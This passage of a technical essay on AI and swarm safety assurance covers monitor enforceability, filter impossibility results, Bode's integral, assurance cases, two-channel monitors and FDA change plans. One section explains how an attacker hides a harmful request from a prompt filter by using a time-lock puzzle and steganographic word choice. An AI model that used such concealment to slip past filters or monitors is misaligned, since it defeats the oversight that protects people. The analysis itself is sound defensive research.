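Even some safety properties cannot be enforced by halting. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the lift" is a safety property because it has a deadline, but time keeps passing after the lift halts. If the rule measured waiting in the lift's own steps instead of seconds, a monitor could enforce it by halting the lift before the limit was reached, but this would not help the people waiting.

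Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) prove a more encouraging result than Schneider's limit in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. They require a good monitor to be sound and also transparent, which means that it leaves every obedient run unchanged. A halting monitor can be both for any safety property, as long as doing nothing is acceptable and a computer can always tell whether the run so far obeys the rule. For such properties, complete separation is possible in principle, even if the same program produces both the good runs and the bad ones. The proof assumes that the monitor can stop every action before it takes effect.

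Monitors can enforce more properties if they can also hold back actions and insert new ones. Suppose a software agent has to change several files, and the project works only when all the changes are complete. The monitor can make each change appear to the agent to have taken effect, keep the changes in a separate copy, and release them together once the project passes its tests. Ligatti and colleagues prove that such monitors can enforce every reasonable "infinite renewal" property. Under such a property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to an acceptable state. Infinite renewal properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties, and some that are neither.

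One liveness property of this kind is "a program that does anything must eventually record an audit". The monitor holds back the program's actions until the program records the audit. If it never does, the monitor releases nothing, so the rule is satisfied but the program does no useful work.

The monitor still cannot enforce other liveness properties. One example is that every jacket in the cloakroom should eventually return to its owner. If guests keep arriving, the robots may never have returned every jacket at any one time, so the monitor has no completed state to wait for. Ligatti and colleagues give the equivalent example of programs that open and close shared resources.

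Some actions are also impossible to hold back. A monitor cannot see the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it, and a robot cannot find out what lies round a corner without going there. Holding back actions therefore suits software agents better than robots.

Both proofs concern monitors whose only information is what the system has done so far. A shield can do more because it also has a model of what may happen next.

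### Messages that a fast filter cannot read

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to prove that for some language models no efficient prompt filter can work. The proof applies to filters that run significantly faster than the model, cannot examine its internals, and must accept ordinary prompts.

Their main proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a fixed amount of time to solve but that its maker can finish quickly. One such puzzle starts with a number r and asks for the result of squaring it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

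key = r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so using more computers does not help. But the maker chose n as the product of two large prime numbers, p and q, and can use them to take a shortcut:

e = 2^t mod ((p − 1)(q − 1)), and then key = r^e mod n

With p = 7 and q = 11, n is 77. Starting from r = 2, ten squarings modulo 77 give 16. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut by dividing 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and computing 2⁴, which is also 16. With large primes and billions of squarings, the shortcut is still quick, but as far as anyone knows, people without the primes have to do all the squarings.

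An attacker can use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request:

1. The attacker encrypts the request with the key, and combines the result with the puzzle. To anyone without time to solve the puzzle, this looks like a string of random digits.
2. The attacker writes an innocent prompt. Wherever an ordinary writer might choose at random between several words, the attacker lets the digits decide.
3. The filter sees a prompt that it cannot distinguish from ordinary ones.
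4. The model reads the digits back from the choice of words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

An observer with unlimited time could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, so the total variation distance between them may be large, but the filter has too little time to detect the difference. Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions in which the model cooperates with the attacker through cryptographic keys. In those versions, a filter that cannot break the encryption fails even if it can run longer than the model.

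The proof shows that there are models no such filter can protect, not that every model is like that. Ordinary models do not search their prompts for hidden digits or spend their time on puzzles. Ball and colleagues agree that their model may seem contrived, but they warn against dismissing it. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million in cryptocurrency through a weakness that had once seemed equally artificial. The proof is therefore a good reason not to rely on an outside filter for a model from an untrusted source, but weak evidence that filters will fail on models whose developers know how they trained them.

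Filters on answers have more information, but Ball and colleagues prove that they can fail too. In their proof, something outside both the model and the filter determines whether an answer is harmful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that this separation is necessary because, if the filter could compute the harm, that computation would itself be a filter. The theorem therefore applies to harm that nobody can efficiently recognise from the answer, such as a flaw deep inside a complex business plan, and not to a recipe for a known poison.

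One way developers can get round these limits is to let the filter run for as long as the model, which defeats the time-lock but not the versions with secret keys. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a powerful and trustworthy filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. That is not always true, since a system may be good at judging answers without being able to produce them.

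Developers can also have the filter reword each prompt, which may destroy a message hidden in the choice of words. Ball and colleagues prove that this fails if the attacker can mark text in a way that survives the rewording, but they add that fully provable marks of this kind are beyond the current state of the art. Developers can also restrict the model's actions instead of its prompts. If an agent cannot pay out more than 100 dollars, a hidden instruction to pay 1,000 has no effect.

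A monitor that reads the model's internal calculations might also help. In Ball and colleagues' construction, the model holds the decrypted request internally before acting on it, so the monitor might catch the request then. Anthropic's classifiers already use some of the numbers Claude computes internally. The theorem does not cover such monitors, but they could still fail, because a model might process a harmful request in a form that no monitor recognises.

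The theorems of Ball and colleagues support the claim that no efficient external filter can work for every possible model. The researchers also conclude that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement, which goes further than the theorems do.

### Robust yet fragile designs

Control engineers have found that protecting a system against one kind of disturbance can make it more vulnerable to another. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle described complex systems as "robust yet fragile" around 2000. They argued that designs optimised for expected disturbances become very sensitive to unexpected ones, and used forest fires as an example.

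Suppose a forest has 100 rows of trees and room for one firebreak, and a fire burns every row on its side of the break. At present, 95% of fires start in the first ten rows:

| Position of the firebreak | Average loss now | Average loss if 95% of fires start in the other 90 rows |
|---|---|---|
| After row 10 | 14 rows | 86 rows |
| After row 50 | 50 rows | 50 rows |

A forester who designs a firebreak around today's fires loses far fewer trees, but would do much worse if the pattern of fires changed. A safeguard built around known failures has the same weakness. This is a reason to be careful about optimisation, but it does not prove that useful and harmful behaviour cannot be separated. A forester who is unsure where fires will start can put the firebreak in a compromise position, or build a second one at extra cost.

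Bode's integral is a stricter trade-off, which the engineer Hendrik Bode proved for feedback controllers in the 1940s. Let S(ω) be the share of a disturbance at frequency ω that remains after the controller has responded. Below 1, the controller reduces the disturbance, and above 1, it makes the disturbance worse. For a machine that is stable without the controller, and under some further technical conditions,

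∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero upwards

The logarithm is negative where the controller reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so every reduction has to be paid for elsewhere. Suppose a drone's controller halves the effect of wind gusts over a range of frequencies 10 units wide. This contributes 10 × ln 0.5 = −6.9. The amplification needed to balance it depends on how widely the engineers spread it:

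| Width of the range with amplification | Disturbances there grow by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 5 units | 4 |
| 10 units | 2 |
| 20 units | 1.4 |
| 100 units | 1.07 |

Engineers can put the amplification where gusts are rare, or spread it so thinly that it hardly matters. Real motors respond only over a limited range, which restricts how far engineers can spread it. Engineers can also add a sensor that measures the wind before it reaches the drone, because the theorem covers only controllers that react to the resulting error.

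Bode's integral applies to linear controllers, whose response is proportional to the disturbance. It does not apply directly to swarms with complicated rules or to language models, and it concerns sensitivity, not good and bad behaviour. But it shows that a safeguard can work as intended at one frequency and amplify disturbances at another, so designers need to test it against more than the disturbances they designed it to reduce.

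### Purpose and the right to decide

The arguments so far assume that people know which behaviour is harmful, but the same act can be good or bad depending on its purpose. Großmann cites a game-theory result by Mattsson and colleagues that if an AI system cannot tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign users also helps the malicious ones. This is the case where the total variation distance is 0 and the hidden difference is the user's purpose.

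More information about the user can increase the distance. Suppose 80% of the benign users who ask about a toxin can prove that they work in a laboratory, but only 5% of the malicious ones can. Answering only those with proof turns away 95% of the malicious users and 20% of the benign ones, so the distance is at least 0.75. The benign users turned away are those without credentials, such as students and independent researchers.

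Checking users does not help when the useful answer itself contains the harmful information. Großmann gives the example of a developer who asks a model to write a secure chat program. The model recognises an undiscovered flaw in a widely used software library and avoids the affected function. This makes the program safer, but its unusual design may show a reader where the flaw lies. Changing the timing may again help, since the model's owners could report the flaw and wait for a repair before releasing the program. If they cannot wait, people have to decide whether the benefit is worth the harm.

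People may also disagree about what counts as harm. Großmann points out that values differ between groups and change over time, and that AI systems may themselves change them. He cites researchers who have warned that methods for making models safe can also be used for censorship. The same filter might block dangerous instructions in one country and political criticism in another, and measuring its accuracy would not settle which use is legitimate.

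Großmann considers a proposal to base the rules on principles that come out of a fair process, and objects that this only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. That is true, but people already use courts, elections and safety regulators to make decisions when they disagree. An assurer needs a requirement set by somebody with the authority to set it, even if not everybody agrees with it.

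The requirement must be set before the outcome is known. Großmann imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. If language models later caused great harm, someone judging only by results could call the invention harmful, although nobody could have foreseen the harm at the time. Großmann therefore recommends judging behaviour against a target fixed in advance, as negligence law judges people by what they could have known.

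A related argument holds that emergence depends entirely on the observer, so nobody can define it well enough to regulate it. Zwirn disputes this because computational irreducibility does not depend on whether anyone is surprised. Israeli and Goldenfeld take the middle position that a system determines which simplified descriptions of it are valid, and observers choose among them according to their interests. The dispute matters less for safety than it seems to, because whether robots are blocking a fire exit is a fact, whatever anyone calls the process that led them there. But the observer's choice of description, like the choice of markers, can hide some harms.

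### What each argument rules out

None of these arguments shows that useful and harmful behaviour from the same mechanism are always inseparable, but each rules out a particular kind of safeguard or guarantee:

| Argument | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Catching most of the harm at little cost when good and bad behaviour look alike | Observing more, observing something else, or deciding later |
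| Undecidability | An algorithm that correctly judges every possible system | Checking finite or deliberately simple designs, and rejecting any without a proof |
| Enforceability | Enforcing anything except safety properties by halting alone | Holding back or inserting actions, and using a model of what may happen next |
| Prompt filtering | An efficient external filter that works for every model | Filters for ordinary models, limits on actions, and possibly monitors inside the model |
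| Answer filtering | Detecting harm that nobody can efficiently recognise from the answer | Detecting recognisable harm |
| Bode's integral | A linear feedback controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies without amplifying others | Choosing where the amplification occurs, and measuring disturbances in advance |
| Robust yet fragile design | Nothing strictly, but it warns against optimising only for expected conditions | Accepting lower performance or higher cost for wider protection |
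| Purpose | Judging an act by itself when good and bad purposes lead to the same act | Checking users and context, and having an authority set the requirements in advance |

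## Deciding whether the system may be deployed

Someone with the authority, such as a regulator or a hospital's safety manager, has to accept or reject a particular system on the evidence. Arguments about what is possible in principle do not settle whether that system is safe enough to use.

### The top of the assurance case

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. In *Assurance for Complex Systems*, Rushby and Shankar point out that conventional standards usually specify only the evidence, such as which tests to run. This works well in fields that change slowly. For a new kind of system, it is hard to tell whether the evidence serves its purpose unless the builders also write down the claims and arguments.

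Suppose a hospital is considering 40 robots that carry meals, linen, medicines and blood samples. The robots choose their own jobs and routes, and nobody has programmed the traffic pattern. All the numbers for this hospital are invented. The top of the case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Hospital swarm |
|---|---|
| Benefit claimed from emergence | 1,200 deliveries a day, compared with 1,000 for the same robots on a fixed timetable |
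| Harm 1 and its safeguard | Robots block a fire door. A door monitor keeps a robot out of the 2 metres in front of the door while another robot is there |
| Harm 2 and its safeguard | A robot hits someone hard. A limiter slows every robot near people |
| Harm 3 and its safeguard | An urgent blood sample arrives late. A timer calls a porter after 10 minutes |
| Conditions of use | One floor, at most 40 robots, 7 a.m. to 10 p.m., with staff present |
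| What remains unknown | What the swarm does in an evacuation, or with more than 40 robots |

The benefit of the swarm is its improvement over the best alternative that does not rely on emergence. Here that is 200 deliveries a day, so if safeguards reduced the swarm's deliveries by more than 200 a day, the hospital would be better off with the timetable. Each unknown has to become a condition of use, a further test, or a risk that the manager knowingly accepts. A process such as AERoS can supply the supporting detail, and a rule like innocuity can cover functions that nobody requested.

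### Harm let through and useful behaviour lost

Every safeguard needs two measurements: how much harm it lets through and how much useful behaviour it removes. Suppose the builders compare three ways of keeping the fire doors clear. They stage 300 episodes in which the robots would otherwise block a door, and also count deliveries on ordinary days:

| Safeguard | Blockages let through | Deliveries a day |
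|---|---|---|
| None | 300 of 300 | 1,200 |
| All robots stop when two come within 10 metres of a fire door | 0 of 300 | 740 |
| Door monitor | 0 of 300 | 1,164 |
| A learned model predicts crowding and redirects robots | 9 of 300 | 1,188 |

The manager needs the figures for both blockages and deliveries to see that the door monitor is a better choice than the general stop or the learned model. If the builders reported only the blockages, the general stop would look as good as the door monitor, although it removes the whole benefit of the swarm. The learned model would look best on deliveries alone, but it lets 3% of the blockages through. The door monitor missed no blockages in the tests, so by the rule of three it misses less than about 1% of blockages like those.

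Both figures must come from the same version of the safeguard at the same settings. A learned model may stop every blockage at a strict setting and preserve nearly every delivery at a loose one, but have no setting that does both. If the builders claim that both losses are close to zero, they also need to show that harmful and useful behaviour look different early enough, because no test can separate them better than that difference allows.

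### A simple monitor for a complex system

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) calculate how much a simple monitor can reduce the risk from a complex system. Their work grew out of the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary protection system has about 100,000 lines of code and was allowed to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut down. A much simpler, hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down.

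Two such systems seldom fail independently, because some demands are harder than others, so multiplying their failure rates can make joint failures look too rare. Suppose 10% of demands are hard, and each system fails on 1% of those and on none of the rest. Each system then fails on one demand in 1,000, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million demands. Even if the systems fail independently on the hard demands, the true rate is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that multiplication underestimates joint failures whenever the failures are positively related.

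Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking how likely it is that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has four steps:

1. The whole system fails only if the complex system and the monitor both fail.
2. A perfect monitor never fails, so the whole system can fail only if the monitor is imperfect.
3. As a worst case, assume that an imperfect monitor fails every time the complex system does.
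4. The monitor's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, so it gives no information about whether the complex system will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

The result is

chance of failure per demand ≤ failure rate of the complex system × probability that the monitor is imperfect

If the complex system fails on one demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the monitor is imperfect, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. There is a 99% chance that the monitor is perfect and the system never fails in this way, and a 1% chance that the system fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. The bound averages these two cases, so it does not mean that the system will fail once in every 100,000 demands.

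The bound depends on several assumptions:

- The monitor checks the right property. A monitor that perfectly checks the wrong one protects nobody.
- The two systems share no faults. Since this is seldom certain, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for shared faults, such as a common sensor or a misunderstood requirement. With C = 0.00001, the total roughly doubles to 0.00002.
- The engineers measured the complex system's failure rate under the conditions of real use. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can support rates down to about one in 10,000.
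- The evidence for perfection is strong. It might include a very simple design, a formal proof and a clean test record. A single failure in the final tests destroys the claim, and the engineers must replace the monitor.

Shared faults can easily account for most of the chance of failure. In their slides, Rushby and Shankar multiply a 0.001 failure rate by a 0.001 probability of imperfection to get a 1 in a million chance of failure, or 0.999999 reliability. Adding the same C of 0.00001 raises that chance to 11 in a million, 10 of which come from shared faults.

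This bound is almost useless for a learned monitor. A neural network that recognises dangerous crowding will make some mistakes, so the probability that it is imperfect is close to 1, and the bound is barely lower than the complex system's own failure rate. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, likewise restrict the result to cases where one system is simple enough to be possibly perfect. A learned monitor may still prevent many failures, but its builders have to measure how often it catches this system's failures, because the two may fail in the same situations, especially if both learned from similar data.

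### The risk of needless intervention

A monitor also brings a new risk, because it can intervene when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby include both risks in one sum:

total risk = cost of a missed failure × rate of missed failures + cost of a needless intervention × rate of needless interventions

They calculate that a one in 1,000 chance of the monitor being imperfect is low enough for catching failures, since it greatly reduces the first part of the sum, the risk from failures the monitor misses. The second part, the risk from needless interventions, may require a chance as low as one in a million if such an intervention would have very serious consequences. This requirement can be looser if thorough testing shows that even an imperfect monitor would rarely intervene needlessly.

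Attempts to avoid false alarms can allow harm. On the Airbus A340 whose engines ran out of fuel in 2005, a separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a warning, but the warning computer was designed to ignore this warning unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to prevent false alarms, since the main computers had better data. They recommend monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

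The monitor that led to blank screens on American Airlines Flight 903 worked as specified, so formally verifying it would not have prevented the failure. An assurer therefore needs to examine the choice of property to monitor as closely as the program that checks it.

### When a new behaviour appears in use

Tests will not reveal every behaviour, so the case should state who will deal with new ones and how. Rushby (2008), in *How Do We Certify for the Unexpected?*, proposes moving some of the work of assurance from the design stage to the running system. For emergent behaviour, the operators could follow this procedure:

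1. Contain it. If the behaviour threatens a safety limit, the fallback takes over. Otherwise the operators let it continue on a small scale under observation, because an immediate stop would destroy the evidence and might itself be dangerous.
2. Judge it. They record the conditions, try to reproduce the behaviour in simulation, and check it against every requirement. They also ask the people affected about harms that the requirements omit.
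3. Decide what to do:
   - Admit the behaviour if it is harmless or useful, but only under the conditions they have examined. They add it to the record of usual behaviour so that it stops setting off alarms.
   - Forbid it if a safeguard can block it at an acceptable cost. They write a new requirement and measure the safeguard in both ways.
   - Redesign the system if no safeguard can separate the behaviour from useful work. They then repeat the earlier tests, because the repair may produce new behaviour.

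The operators also need to examine a sample of behaviour that looks normal, because an anomaly monitor will not flag a harm that has been present since the first day.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for approving some changes before they happen. Normally, the maker of a medical device needs a new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in December 2022, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer may then make the planned changes without applying again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of a plan for a device that uses AI:

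- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device must achieve.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the AI model, test it and release the update. It also fixes the criteria for accepting the change.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

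The FDA asks manufacturers how they will check that detecting more real cases does not cause an unacceptable rise in false alarms. It also asks how they will monitor the updated device and whether they can return it to an earlier version.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns hospital staff when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real cases. A retrained version that meets these conditions needs no new application. In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to add this to the device's approved uses. This requires a new application because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

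A manufacturer may also need a new application if it departs from the protocol when making a planned change. In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings as planned, but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the protocol. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices* reports that an FDA draft on medical devices in general recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. These plans therefore speed up the changes a manufacturer foresees, but unforeseen changes still need a separate judgement, even when they are useful.

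The current version of the FDA's guidance (2025), issued in final form in August 2025, contains non-binding recommendations. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published the final version of *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). The rules for devices that use generative AI are less settled. Also in August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA has received more than 500 comments.

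### A decision on the hospital swarm

The hospital's safety manager first checks whether the benefit remains with the safeguards in place. With the door monitor, the swarm makes 1,164 deliveries a day, 164 more than the timetable. The other two safeguards have passed similar tests and barely reduce the number of deliveries.

The manager then considers the fire doors. Robots crowd near one about 200 times a day, and their own rules fail to keep it clear on one occasion in 1,000. Without the monitor, the hospital could expect 73 blockages a year. Engineers have formally verified the monitor, which only counts robots in a small zone, and they estimate a 1% chance that it is imperfect. The chance of a blockage is therefore at most 0.00001 per occasion. However, the monitor and the robots use the same position sensors, so the manager asks for a separate sensor at each door.

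It is still unknown how the swarm will behave in an evacuation. The manager approves an eight-week trial on one floor, on condition that staff can send all the robots to their parking bays and that a fire drill takes place in the first week. In the drill, the robots clear the corridors in 90 seconds, within the two-minute limit.

In the second week, five robots start circling slowly outside the pharmacy at midday. The pattern resembles an ant mill, and an anomaly monitor raises an alarm. Staff let the robots continue but limit the circle to six robots. They find that it works as a moving queue, which each robot leaves when the counter is free. The average wait falls from six minutes to four, and the corridor stays clearer than when robots stood in line. The manager permits the behaviour in that hall, with the limit of six, and requires a new review if the hospital puts beds there.

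In the fifth week, a nurse on the most distant ward complains about late medicines. The traffic looks orderly and no alarm has sounded. The hospital requires 95% of medicines to arrive within 20 minutes, and the swarm achieves 96%:

| Destination | Medicine deliveries a day | Late | On time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant ward | 20 | 16 | 20% |
| All other wards | 480 | 4 | 99% |
| Whole hospital | 500 | 20 | 96% |

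Each robot takes the nearest waiting job, so the distant ward usually comes last. The same rule makes the swarm fast, so the manager wants to keep it. The hospital first sends a porter to the ward, and the manager applies the 95% requirement to each ward separately. The builders then change the rule so that a parcel gains priority the longer it waits. On average, 19 of the ward's 20 daily medicines now arrive on time, and the swarm makes 1,150 deliveries a day. The builders repeat the 300 door tests with the new rule and find no blockages.

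The trial ends without a blocked fire door. Over the 56 days, the robots' own rules probably failed about 11 times, so a monitor that never worked would almost certainly have been noticed. A monitor that missed one failure in ten would still have had about a one-in-three chance of a clean trial, so the case still relies mainly on the formal proof.

The manager approves the swarm for a year on the same floor, with at most 40 robots. The approval includes a change plan that lets the builders adjust how quickly waiting parcels gain priority, provided the door tests remain clean, every ward meets the 95% requirement, and the swarm makes at least 1,100 deliveries a day. If any ward misses its target two days in a row, the builders must restore the previous version. Adding robots or another floor requires a new decision.

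### Signs of a weak case

An assurer should ask for more evidence, or reject the system, if the case has any of these weaknesses:

- The builders compare the swarm with doing nothing, although a simpler system could provide most of the benefit.
- They report the harm prevented but not the useful behaviour lost, or take the two figures from different settings.
- They report no incidents without stating how many tests they ran, under what conditions, and what they looked for.
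- They give only averages, which can hide serious harm to a small group.
- They multiply the failure rates of two complex systems, or treat a learned monitor as possibly perfect.
- They give no estimate for faults that the system and its safeguard share.
- They state a monitor's accuracy but not how many false alarms staff should expect each day when real harm is rare.
- They list no unknowns, or list them without a condition, a test or a named person who accepts the risk.
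- Nobody has both the authority and the means to stop the system when a new behaviour appears.
- The change plan permits "improvements" without naming them or fixing the tests in advance.
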